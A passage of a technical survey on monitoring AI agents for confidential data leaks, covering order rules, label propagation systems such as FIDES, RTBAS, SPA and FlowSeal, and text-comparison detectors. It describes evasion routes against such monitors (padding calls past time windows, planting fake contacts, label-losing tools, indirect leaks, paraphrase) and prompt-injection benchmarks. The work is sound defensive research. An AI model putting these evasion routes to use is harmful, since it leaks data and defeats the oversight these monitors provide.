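A monitor could instead store each channel's clearance to avoid the lookup, but stored clearances go out of date. If it recorded the project channel as Internal on Monday and the contractor joined on Tuesday, it would miss the violation when the assistant posted Internal data there on Wednesday. If the stored clearance was later updated to Public and stayed there after the contractor left, every Internal post would raise a false alarm.

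Looking up a channel's members at the time of each post misses people who join later, and in many chat systems a new member can read old messages. A contractor who joins on Tuesday can read an Internal message that was allowed on Monday, without any further call by the agent. To prevent this, someone has to check the channel's history before adding a member. If an agent can add members or share folders, the monitor should treat those calls as sinks too, even though they contain no data.

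The record of the call should include the list of members or the clearance at the time of the post, because the list may have changed by the time reviewers check the trace.

Outside destinations often have no member list. Microsoft suggests treating unapproved web addresses as public. For the payroll firm in variant C, the contract sets the clearance.

### What a wrong label does

Labelling errors spread because a monitor that tracks labels gives each message the highest label of anything the agent has read. Suppose someone has marked a project template as Restricted when it should be Internal. Every message an agent sends after opening it raises an alarm, unless the destination is cleared for Restricted data. If 50 sessions a day open the template and each then sends four messages to Internal channels, one wrong label causes 200 false alarms a day.

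Now suppose nobody has labelled the salary file, and the monitor treats unlabelled files as Public. The project documents and the calendar are Internal, so the assistant's message is labelled Internal. If the assistant posts the salary in an all-staff channel with Internal clearance, the monitor raises no alarm. If it posts the salary in the contractor channel, the monitor still raises an alarm, because Internal is above the channel's Public clearance, but the alarm mentions only Internal data. A manager who thinks the alarm is about a meeting time may well approve the message without realising that it contains the salary.

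A missing label can go unnoticed for years because it gets in nobody's way, whereas staff will soon complain about a label that is too high.

Small error rates add up over a session. In the test of 1,000 documents, patterns misclassified 12.8% of the safe ones and the trained model misclassified 2.0%. If an agent reads ten safe documents and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is about 75% with patterns (1 − 0.872¹⁰) and about 18% with the trained model (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real errors probably cluster in similar documents, which would lower both figures for many sessions and raise them for a few.

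Thornton and colleagues measured how often a system wrongly released or wrongly refused documents, in tests with no attacker and no chain of calls. Under their own labels, the system should have allowed 259 of the 2,520 combinations of person and document and refused the other 2,261. With labels written by models, it wrongly allowed between 9 and 64 combinations (0.4% to 2.8% of those it should have refused) and wrongly refused between 26 and 100 (10% to 39% of those it should have allowed). GPT-5.4's labels led to the fewest wrongful releases but the most wrongful refusals, so choosing a labelling model involves a trade-off between the two errors.

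A company still has to decide how to treat files with no label. Treating them as Public causes misses, and treating them as Restricted causes false alarms in any session that opens one. *APPA* (2026) describes a way to postpone the choice. The system keeps a provisional label and a list of sources whose labels are missing, and lets the agent keep working with the data. Labels filled in later can only make the provisional label stricter. If any are still missing when the system has to decide whether to allow a call, it refuses the call. This avoids alarms in sessions that never send anything, but if an agent reads a harmless unlabelled file and then tries to post a message, someone will still need to label the file first.

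## Rules about the order of tool calls

Once a monitor has a trace and labels, the simplest way to detect a boundary crossing is to raise an alarm whenever a sensitive read comes before a write to a less restricted place. This rule uses only the order of the calls, the label on what the agent read and the clearance of the place it wrote to, so it works even with logs that leave out the text the agent sends.

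### The rule as a state machine

A state machine is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a particular event occurs. The rule for Restricted data needs two states. The machine starts in Clear, which means the agent has read no Restricted data, and moves to Armed when the agent reads some.

| State | Event | Alarm? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Agent reads Restricted data | No | Armed |
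| Clear | Any other call | No | Clear |
| Armed | Agent writes to a destination with lower clearance | Yes | Armed |
| Armed | Any other call | No | Armed |
| Either | Software empties the model's context | No | Clear |

The last row is the reset condition. The machine stays Armed after an alarm because the salary is still in the model's context. If a blocked post returned the machine to Clear, the agent's next post would go through.

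In the personnel example, the search of project documents leaves the machine in Clear. Reading the salary file moves it to Armed, and reading the calendar doesn't change the state. The fourth call then raises an alarm in all three variants. The alarm is correct in variant A (the leaked salary) but false in variant B (the approved meeting time). The rule can't distinguish the two because their calls, labels and channel are identical. The alarm is also false in variant C, because the rule treats the payroll firm as a Public destination unless someone has recorded the contract.

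The rule's one strength is that rewording can't defeat it. "A little over eighty thousand" raises the same alarm as the exact figure. If the labels are right and the record is complete, the rule catches every crossing of Restricted data within a single context. It can still miss a salary that the agent saves in an unlabelled note and reads back after a context reset.

Covering Internal data requires a second copy of the machine, which is armed when the agent reads Internal data and raises an alarm if a later call sends data to a Public destination. Most sessions in a company read something Internal, so this copy would raise an alarm on nearly every message in the contractor channel.

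Software for writing such rules exists. Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* describes an arrow operator that matches one event followed by another. A sample rule in the company's *Guardrails Reference* fires when the agent receives the output of an inbox tool and later calls an email tool. The rule fires whether or not the email contains anything from the inbox, although the documentation describes this as matching the data flow.

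A check on single calls can't detect a violation when every call is legitimate by itself. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tests four kinds of rule about order, history or count, each on a trace of this kind. State machines caught all four violations and raised no alarm on a compliant trace, while a single-call check caught none. The researchers designed the traces this way, so the test shows what order rules can express but not how often they are wrong.

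### Measured false alarms

The best measurements of ordering rules come from tests on hijacked agents, not on data crossing classification boundaries. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions to hijack agents doing banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Each of their five rules required approval before a risky action, such as moving money or sending data out. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

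The order of the calls did not affect these results. In AgentDojo, the user gives only one instruction, at the start, so no run contains an approval and the rules fire on every risky action. In the banking tasks, which often require moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules good enough to choose runs for human review, but not to block calls.

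No published study seems to give a false-positive rate for an order rule applied to classification labels, but the MCPHunt tests allow a rough guess. In those tests, GPT-5.4 copied a credential in 90 of 351 traces. If the agent read the credential and then wrote to a place with lower clearance in all 351, the rule would have flagged every trace. About three quarters of those alarms would have been false, even if every required transfer counted as a real crossing.

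### Time windows

Returning the machine to Clear after a set time or number of calls can reduce false alarms. For example, the software library open-mcp-guardrails can be set to check only the last N calls.

In the personnel example, the assistant reads the salary file in the second call and posts in the fourth. If the window covers the two calls before the post, the rule flags both A and B. If it covers only the calendar call just before the post, the rule flags neither, so no window length flags A and passes B. Using a window makes sense only if older data has less influence on what the agent writes, which is doubtful for a language model because the salary stays in its context until software removes it. An attacker could also evade the rule by having the agent make a few harmless calls before sending the data.

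The number of false alarms a time window would remove is unknown. None of the three benchmarks Kekatos and colleagues examined recorded the time of each call.

A time limit on an approval makes more sense, because it makes the rule stricter as time passes. In logs that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves, a rule allowed an export only if consent had been given within the previous 24 hours. The monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after. With such a limit, the manager's approval in variant B would not cover a post made a month later.

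Checking approvals isn't enough, though. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested two monitors on seven scripted workflows. The monitor that checked only a report's text and destination missed absent and expired approvals. The other, which checked the sequence of events, missed a secret report that arrived labeled as not secret.

### Destination lists

A rule can also skip destinations that the company trusts. Invariant Labs gives a version of its inbox rule that is meant to fire only for addresses outside the company. As printed, the pattern tests only the first character after the @ sign and exempts any domain that starts with a letter found in "ourcompany.com", so an email to a yahoo.com address would not trigger the rule. The example is only an illustration, but this kind of mistake is easy to make, and no alarm would reveal it.

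Kekatos and colleagues tried building the list of recipients from the trace. Their narrower rules fire only if the recipient hasn't already appeared in a structured field, such as the sender of a past payment or a calendar participant. These results also concern hijacked agents.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any bank transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% of 25 |
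| Transfer to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% of 25 |
| Any sending or sharing in office tasks | 42.5% | 15.2% of 46 |
| Email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% of 46 |

The numbers of harmless runs are small. Across all models' recorded runs, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and 37 in 1,376 harmless office runs, and added no new ones.

However, an attacker can write to such a list. When the researchers planted one line that presented the attacker as an existing contact, the banking rule stopped flagging 94% of the runs it had previously flagged, and the office rule stopped flagging 99%. They fixed this by accepting a recipient only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines then had no effect, and the rates in the table stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still avoid being flagged.

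A known recipient may not be cleared to receive the data. The contractors in variant A are in the company directory, so a rule that exempts known contacts would let the assistant tell them the salary. The list must give each destination's clearance and, for outside firms, the kind of data the contract covers. An entry for the payroll firm removes the false alarm in variant C. The list doesn't help with variant B, because the contractor channel does have Public clearance.

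The rule also needs a complete list of sinks, including some tools that look like sources. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that many false alarms came from calls that only looked something up. It therefore exempts 44 of AgentDojo's 69 tools, all of which read the user's own data and have no outside effect. It doesn't exempt the tool that fetches web pages, because an agent can send data out in the URL it requests.

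### Exceptions for particular tasks

Some companies will want to allow a sequence in one task and forbid it in others. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that combines order rules with a profile of what each task permits. In the paper's example, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is acceptable on its own, but the system blocks the update because the records could flow to an outside service. Exceptions can permit such flows when a task needs them.

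The system decided all 20 test scenarios correctly, 12 with a single call and 8 with several. A version without the rules about combinations wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. When the researchers also removed some exceptions and other rules, it wrongly blocked two single calls. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended. It doesn't show the false-positive rate in a company, which the researchers don't estimate. The rules took negligible time to run, and most of the work was in writing and checking them.

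An exception for payroll runs would permit variant C, but also any other matching transfer during a payroll run, including one that a planted instruction requested. An exception for project updates would be worse because it would permit both A and B, which are the same task. Allowing only B requires the manager's approval to apply to one particular message. The monitor then has to compare the message's text with what the manager approved, which a rule about order can't do.

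### Toxic flow analysis

To write order rules, a company needs to know which sequences to watch for. Invariant Labs (2025) published toxic flow analysis, a method that searches for dangerous sequences among the tools an agent could use.

Invariant Labs' analysis first builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. It then finds sequences with a dangerous combination of labels and scores them, though Invariant Labs doesn't give the scoring formula.

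Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a data-leak flow as a combination of untrusted content, private data and a public sink. One tool can supply all three, as GitHub's did in the attack described earlier. Snyk Labs' *Cursor Jira MCP Vulnerability Explained* describes an agent that uses separate tools to read tickets from Jira (a system for tracking work), open local files and make web requests. It adds that many other combinations meet the definition.

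According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the method can use both the agent's configuration and records of agents in production. Snyk's current scanner, Agent Scan, works before the agent runs. It reads configuration files and fetches tool descriptions from MCP servers but doesn't store or log the contents of tool calls, so it can warn that a leak is possible but can't detect one. It also can't distinguish Variants A, B and C, because they use the same kinds of tool. A company could use the scan results to decide which sequences need an order rule, and apply those rules to live calls.

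Like Microsoft's sample rule for Teams, the definition of a data-leak flow fits prompt injection better than boundary crossings. It leaves out variant A if the assistant reads only trusted company files. Dropping the condition about untrusted content would cover variant A but produce warnings for many more agents. Users can already silence a warning by whitelisting a tool, but the tool then appears in green even if the scanner finds a problem with it.

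Neither Invariant Labs nor Snyk gives a false-positive rate for the method. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, rated it "Assess" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) and kept that rating in an April 2026 update. In the update, Thoughtworks strongly encourages teams to use the method but includes no measurements.

### AgentRaft

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, go a step further and run the sequences to find out which ones leak. AgentRaft is a test for developers to use before release, not a live monitor. It looks for data that an agent passes on beyond what the user asked for or the task needs:

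over-exposed data = (sent data − (requested data ∪ necessary data)) ∩ retrieved data

For example, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor, and the agent also sends the card number and security code.

AgentRaft first finds pairs of tool functions where the output of one has a suitable type to be the input of the other. A language model removes pairs that make no sense, and a search through the rest finds every loop-free chain from a source to a sink. Another model writes user requests intended to make the agent follow each chain. AgentRaft then runs the agent, marks the retrieved data that wasn't requested, and records whether that data reaches the sink. Three language models vote on whether the data was necessary for the task.

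Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public directory, but they ran the test on four agents of their own, which had 121 functions in total. AgentRaft found 608 chains and tried each with five requests. In 347 chains (57.1%), at least one request led the agent to send unnecessary data. Of the 3,035 requests, 38.2% had this result.

The three-model vote was fairly accurate. In a sample of 400 requests that had exposed data, it found 98.3% of the unnecessary fields, and 97.5% of the fields it flagged were unnecessary. It wrongly flagged 16 of 332 necessary fields, a false-positive rate of 4.8%. In the office scenario, GPT-4.1 alone wrongly flagged 32 of 94 necessary fields, while the vote wrongly flagged 4 of 95. The sample left out requests in which AgentRaft had found no exposure, so these figures don't measure how many leaks AgentRaft missed in those requests.

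In the office scenario, AgentRaft found 93 of 94 leaking chains (98.9%) with 150 requests, while requests written without the graph found 11. But AgentRaft's full run of 770 requests also found 94 leaking chains, so the 98.9% may only measure agreement with that longer run. The 150 requests took about 29 minutes and 1.15 million tokens (the units of text that models process), or roughly 12,000 tokens per leaking chain.

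As in the ToolMinimize tests, sending unnecessary data doesn't always cross a classification boundary. AgentRaft can also miss a crossing that the user asked for. If a user told the assistant to post the salary to the contractors, AgentRaft would count the salary as requested data. AgentRaft has an exact list of what the user wanted sent because it writes the requests itself. A live monitor lacks that list, since a real user may only ask for "a project update".

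## Carrying labels forward from call to call

Label propagation, or taint tracking, gives each result, message and saved file the labels of everything that may have influenced it. Unlike an order rule, it can track a salary saved in a note. Its simplest form still raises the same alarms as the order rule in variants A, B and C. More complex forms can distinguish the leaked salary from the approved meeting time, but they either restrict how the agent works or rely on another model's judgement.

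### The algorithm in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. They start from a basic version that keeps one label for everything in the model's context:

1. The context starts with the label of the user's request, which is normally Public.
2. When a tool returns a result, the context takes the join of its old label and the result's label.
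3. The model's next output inherits the context's label, because there is no precise way to trace which parts of the context the model used.
4. If that output is a tool call, the call and all its arguments carry the same label.
5. A policy compares the label with the destination and stops the call if the destination isn't cleared for it.
6. If the call goes ahead, its result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and whatever the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets that label too.

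Under step 6, any note the assistant saves after reading the salary file becomes Restricted, and so does any later session that opens the note. The rule is so conservative that even public web results become Restricted if the assistant searches after reading the file, since the search terms might have contained the salary.

With ordered labels, the new context level is the higher of the old level and the result's level, and a call may go ahead if that level is no higher than the destination's clearance. With lists of permitted readers, the new list keeps only the readers on both the old list and the result's list, and everyone at the destination must be on it.

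Suppose a company has three employees, Ana, Ben and Carla, and an agent reads three files.

| File | Who may read it | Who may read the agent's output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | Ana, Ben, Carla | Ana, Ben, Carla (3 people) |
| Salary file | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben (2 people) |
| Supplier contract | Ben, Carla | Ben (1 person) |

The agent may now write to Ben but not to a channel that Ben and Carla share, because Carla isn't allowed to see salaries. If the agent then opens a file that only Ana and Carla may read, the set becomes empty and the agent can't send anything to anyone.

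Reader sets are stricter than ordered labels here because they keep each file's permitted readers separate. If the salary file and the contract are both Restricted, ordered labels treat them alike, so a salary could reach anyone with Restricted clearance.

### The three variants and label creep

In the personnel example, the context's level rises as follows.

| Step | Level of the data | Context level |
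|---|---|---|
| User's request | 1 (Public) | 1 |
| Search project documents | 2 (Internal) | max(1, 2) = 2 |
| Read the salary file | 3 (Restricted) | max(2, 3) = 3 |
| Read the calendar | 2 (Internal) | max(3, 2) = 3 |

The post inherits level 3 and the contractor channel has clearance 1, so the policy stops it. That is right in variant A.

In variant B, the post contains only the meeting time, yet it carries the same Restricted label. The manager approved the release of an Internal calendar entry, so the approval doesn't match the post's label. This is label creep, in which the agent's label rises during a session until even harmless calls raise alarms. Step 6 spreads the problem to other sessions. If the assistant saves the meeting time in a note, the note is Restricted too, and so is the context of every agent that later reads it.

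In variant C, the result depends on how the administrator has recorded the payroll contract. With ordered labels, the administrator could give the payroll firm Restricted clearance, but the firm could then also receive medical records. With reader sets, the administrator could add the firm as a reader of only the salary file. This is more precise, but it doesn't work in this session because the assistant has also read project documents and a calendar that the firm may not see. Intersecting the reader sets removes the firm, so the policy blocks a transfer that the contract allows.

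### Why rewording doesn't help, and what can go wrong

Like the order rule, label tracking catches a salary even when the agent rewords it, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on the words it writes. Label tracking still catches the salary after it has passed through notes and other sessions.

This protection depends on accurate labels. FIDES labels the user's message Public by default, so if someone pastes a salary into the request, FIDES lets the agent post it anywhere. A company can choose another default, but this would trigger more alarms. Labels inferred from circumstances can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues assume an email's readers are its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely.

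The tools have to preserve labels too. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages labeled as public. An agent could send itself a private message and read it back as public. Data also loses its label if a file store drops the label when the agent saves a note, or if a shell command uploads a file without passing through the monitor.

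### Lowering a label on purpose

A join can only make a label stricter, so a system that allows exceptions needs a separate declassification step. In the most precise form, an authorised person approves one message to one destination. That would resolve variant B, but someone has to read the message first.

FIDES can also declassify data automatically. One of its policies allows an otherwise forbidden flow if nothing untrusted has influenced the call, on the assumption that the flow is then intentional. Like Microsoft's sample rule for Teams, this policy would let variant A through if the company trusts its own files. But Costa and colleagues note that models misread instructions and make unnecessary calls even when all their data is trusted.

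The other automatic method limits how much information can get out by having a separate model read the protected data and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. FIDES records the format alongside the label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text. This is a reasonable defense against prompt injection, because a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for planted instructions.

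It is much weaker as protection for secrets. A meeting time chosen from the 80 half-hour slots in a working week carries log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. A salary rounded to the nearest thousand between $40,000 and $119,000 carries the same amount, because it also has 80 possible values. A limit loose enough for the meeting time in variant B would let the rounded salary through, and seven yes-or-no answers would reveal it too. A single bit can fully reveal some secrets, such as whether the company plans to dismiss someone.

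### Keeping results out of the planning model's view

The full version of FIDES is designed to keep the context's label from rising. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call. The contents keep their own label, and the context's label does not change.

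If the agent needs something from inside a variable, it can query a second, isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label joins the context's label with the labels of everything the second model was given. The agent can also open a variable itself, but this raises the context's label as before.

This would separate all three variants. In B, the isolated model extracts only the time from the calendar, so the post is Internal, which the manager's approval covers. In A, any sentence based on the salary file is Restricted, however the isolated model words it. In C, the salary keeps its own list of permitted readers when it goes to the payroll firm, because the project documents no longer shrink that list. But this depends on how the agent divides up the work. If it has the isolated model summarise the salary file and the calendar together, the meeting time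 comes out Restricted again.

Hiding data also leaves an indirect route open. Suppose the assistant opens the salary variable and then posts one of two Public documents, depending on whether the salary is above $80,000. Each document arrives in its own variable with a Public label, so a policy that checks only the attached text allows the post. Anyone who knows how the document was chosen learns whether the salary is above $80,000. Costa and colleagues accept this because, in their view, closing the route would essentially require forbidding every write to a public place after a secret read, which is what the order rule does.

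FIDES was tested on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. The "basic" agent keeps one label for the whole context. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack. All columns use GPT-4o except the last, which uses OpenAI's o1.

| Tasks | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, with checks | FIDES with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
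| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The second column shows the effect of label creep. Checks on a single label halved the number of tasks the agent could finish. Hiding data in variables recovered about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o. With o1, FIDES completed about 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks, because o1 was better at using the variables. Both models are old, and a current one might do better. But some tasks will fail with any model, such as those where the agent must read a bill from an untrusted file and then pay it.

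With checks on, no attack achieved its goal by the researchers' own count, but these results concern hijacked agents. In the tests, FIDES hid data only for being untrusted, never for being confidential, so nobody has measured how well hiding works for variants like A and B. Costa and colleagues give no figures for running time or cost, but say that querying the isolated model increases both.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates the model that plans from the one that reads. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into program code, and a quarantined model interprets the tools' output but can't change the code. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for those records. A payroll tool's policy could require, as variant C does, that the data came from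 the salary file and that the recipient is the contracted firm. But someone has to write a policy for every tool, and a mistake in any of them can let data out.

### Tracking only the messages that influenced a reply

In variant B, the salary file was in the context but did not affect the post. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2024) tries to detect such cases. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a smaller part of the context that leads the model to much the same reply. It then regenerates the reply from that part alone and gives the new reply only that part's labels.

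For the meeting time, the monitor could remove the salary file and find that the assistant still writes "Thursday at ten", so the new post would be labeled Internal. In variant A, the sentence about pay would change or disappear without the file, so the monitor would have to keep the file and its Restricted label. In effect, the method adds a second run, which an ordinary monitor doesn't have. A mistake in choosing which messages to remove shouldn't cause a leak, because the model that writes the final reply never receives the removed messages.

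The drawback is that the method must try many combinations. Zhong and colleagues, who propose a competing method, estimate that the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six labels. They also note that the method labels only the reply. It has no rule for carrying labels through tool calls and no check against a policy, so it would have to be part of a larger system.

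### Hiding unneeded messages before each call

Before the agent acts, a screener in Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, marks the parts of the history that the next step needs, using a single check instead of many trials. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts and blanks out everything with a stricter label than the joined one. The agent then chooses its next call using what is left. If the joined label doesn't satisfy the tool's policy, RTBAS prompts the user.

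The screener can be a second language model that reads the history, or a small network trained to estimate which passages influence the output. The network was right 81% of the time on test data. Errors at this stage should be safe, because the agent can't leak a message it can't see. The system asks the user a needless question if the screener keeps too much, and the agent lacks something it needs if the screener keeps too little.

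The screener should hide the salary file when the request is to write a project update, since the update doesn't need it. The assistant in variant A would then have no salary to post. The company would get its update without an alarm or a leak, which is better than blocking the message.

Zhong and colleagues tested for accidental disclosure as well as hijacking, which is unusual in this field. They wrote 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking, with private data such as card numbers in the agent's context, and decided by hand which tasks should require asking the user. They calculated error rates over all 37 tasks. A system that hides all private data and never asks missed 19, so presumably 19 tasks required asking and 18 didn't. The table uses those two groups.

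| Method | Needless questions (of 18) | Missed questions (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0 | 19 |
| Ask whenever private data is present | 11 | 0 |
| RTBAS with a language model as screener | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with the trained network | 6 | 4 |

On this count, the language-model screener has a recall of 79% and a false-positive rate of about 17%, about twice the 8.1% that Zhong and colleagues report. Both estimates are rough because there are so few tasks. The tests also cover private data sent to outside services, not data carrying a company's classification labels. They count booking a flight with the user's card as a case that needs a question, so many of the "real" cases resemble variant C more than variant A.

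On AgentDojo, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policy. Without an attack, it lowered task completion by 10% with the language model and 7.4% with the network. The Slack tasks were affected most, with 22% and 33% completed respectively, because many require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on its content. The tests skipped every call that would have required asking the user, so more tasks would have been completed if a user had approved the legitimate calls.

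RTBAS roughly doubles the time and money needed to run an agent. On the banking tasks, average time rose from 4.4 seconds to 9.7 with the language model and 8.7 with the network, and the price per task rose from 1.5 cents to 3.2 and 2.8, respectively.

### Planning the calls first

Girrens and Wang published SPA in August 2026. In SPA, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with steps for calling tools, interpreting text, branching and repeating. The model never sees the results. Because the plan states which result feeds which later step, a checker can calculate every label in advance:

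level of a step = max(levels of its inputs, levels of the conditions that decide whether it runs)

A plan for variant B would read the calendar, have an isolated model extract the time, and post it. The salary file isn't an input to the extraction or the post, so the post is Internal even if the plan also reads that file for another purpose. The second part of the formula accounts for the indirect route, which FIDES does not. If the plan posts a document only when the salary is above $80,000, the post is Restricted whatever the document contains.

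SPA also keeps labels between requests by storing each result with its label, so a salary saved on Monday is still Restricted when a plan uses it on Tuesday. In later requests, the model receives a description of the stored result but not its contents. In a version of AgentDojo that splits each task into several requests, later requests retrieved the earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available.

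The drawback is that a plan can't adapt to what the agent finds. If any tool call in the plan would break a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't ask the model for another. In text shown to the user, it blanks out only the forbidden item. With GPT-5.4-nano, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of all trials, while the share of successful attacks fell from 0.4% to zero. Planning first had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so on this benchmark the checks lowered task completion by 24 percentage points and added very little protection.

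That figure is probably too pessimistic for a company concerned with classification boundaries. Most rejections came from SPA's trust rules, which stop untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools. A company could apply only the rules about who may see what, but Girrens and Wang don't report how SPA performs with those rules alone. They also don't give its running time or cost in their main results.

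### Using labels to choose what to compare

All these methods try to work out the correct label for a message. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) uses labels for a narrower purpose. Its system, FlowSeal, starts from a list of sensitive records, each with its owner, text and permitted recipients. Software outside the agent intercepts every tool call and tracks which of these records the agent has read. When the agent combines several records, the result inherits all their restrictions.

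When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal looks up the recipient. It allows writes to approved recipients and blocks writes to banned ones. For everyone else, it sends the proposed text and the records the agent may have used to an isolated language model, which must reply SAFE or BLOCKED. A SAFE verdict is a declassification: the text has inherited a high label, but the checker has found nothing from the records in it. (Shim and colleagues also write that every record counts as read from the start. Taken literally, this would send the checker the whole list.)

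In variant A, the checker compares "a little over eighty thousand" with the salary file and should block the post. In variant B, it should find nothing from the salary file, only the calendar entry that the manager has approved. But the final decision now depends on how a model reads the text, so the check is no longer immune to rewording. Shim and colleagues say that paraphrase is the checker's main weakness, and that the checker also blocks some harmless messages that mention a record by name.

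FlowSeal was tested against people who try to talk an agent into disclosing someone else's data. These tests measure whether protected data reaches the wrong reader, though they don't cover prompt injection or accidental disclosure. Across eight kinds of attempt, FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. The next table shows the checker's contribution in one of these tests and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

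| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row shows roughly what would happen with labels alone if every recipient were unknown and nobody answered requests for approval. The agent couldn't finish anything. Comparing the text recovers most of the lost work with hardly any more leakage. In fact, the version that blocks everything scored slightly worse on leaks than the full system, so differences of a percentage point are probably noise.

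In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, no items leaked under FlowSeal, compared with 34.7% under a defence that only advises the agent. However, that test counted a leak only if a fact appeared word for word, so it would have missed variant A. In the main tests, FlowSeal added about 18% to the cost of a run and 37% to its running time, far less than RTBAS adds.

FlowSeal does much worse when the data is supposed to be shared. Shim and colleagues rewrote their scenarios as legitimate requests and had the data's owner agree whenever the agent asked. With FlowSeal, the agent delivered only 32.7% of the records, compared with between 61.0% and 85.6% under four defences based on prompts or output filters. The agent asked for consent less often under FlowSeal, so many permitted transfers never took place.

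The written rules also leave some doubt about what an approval covers. In one place, Shim and colleagues tie it to particular records. In another, an approval moves the recipient into the approved group, to which every write is allowed. Under the second reading, a payroll firm approved to receive one salary record could then receive medical records without any check.

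## Comparing what was read with what was sent

Label tracking blocks the meeting time along with the salary because it doesn't examine the wording of the post. A monitor can instead compare the post with the files the agent has read. If the post contains something from the salary file, the monitor raises an alarm, and if it contains only a calendar entry, the monitor can let it through. This can distinguish variant A from variant B without changing how the agent works. However, the monitor has to recognise a salary even when the agent has reworded it, which label tracking doesn't require.

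*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a detector of this kind. It works from a session's log, which includes the prompts, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and anything it saved to memory. An administrator lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint uses four methods to compare the outgoing text with what the agent read earlier. If it finds no match, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

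Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to detect whether material from an outsider, such as a malicious web page, had reached a sensitive tool, so their evidence mostly concerns hijacked agents. The same comparisons would work with the salary file as the source and the contractor channel as the sink, but a company would also have to check the file's label against the channel's clearance.

### Planted markers

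When a source returns text, NeuroTaint appends a random marker, such as "NT-7f3a-9c2e", and later searches for it in outgoing calls:

marker score = 1 if the sent text contains the marker, and 0 otherwise

A long random marker is very unlikely to turn up by chance, so a match shows that the agent copied something from that result. It doesn't show that the agent copied the salary, since the marker can be copied without it. In variant A, the agent writes its own sentence and has no reason to include the marker, so this check misses the leak. Putting the marker at the end of a long document seems to make it less likely to survive summaries that cut off the end, though Cai and colleagues say it helps.

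In the MCPHunt tests, Li and colleagues used the fake credentials as markers. A company can't replace its real salaries with fakes, but it can search outgoing calls for the real values. This works well for API keys, which are long and random, but less well for a salary like "$84,000", which could just as easily be a marketing budget. MCPHunt also matches parts of a credential, but only those with at least ten characters, so this partial matching would miss "$84,000", which has seven.

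### Shared text

NeuroTaint's next check looks for partial copies using the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

overlap = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text

It raises an alarm if the overlap is at least 0.15. That threshold is far too low if applied literally to characters. Suppose the salary file contains the line "analyst, salary $84,000" and the assistant posts "Thursday at ten", as in variant B. Ignoring capitals, the letters t, s, a and y occur in that order in both texts. This gives an overlap of at least 4/15, or 0.27, so the harmless post would raise an alarm. Longer files make this worse because their letters can spell out almost any short message.

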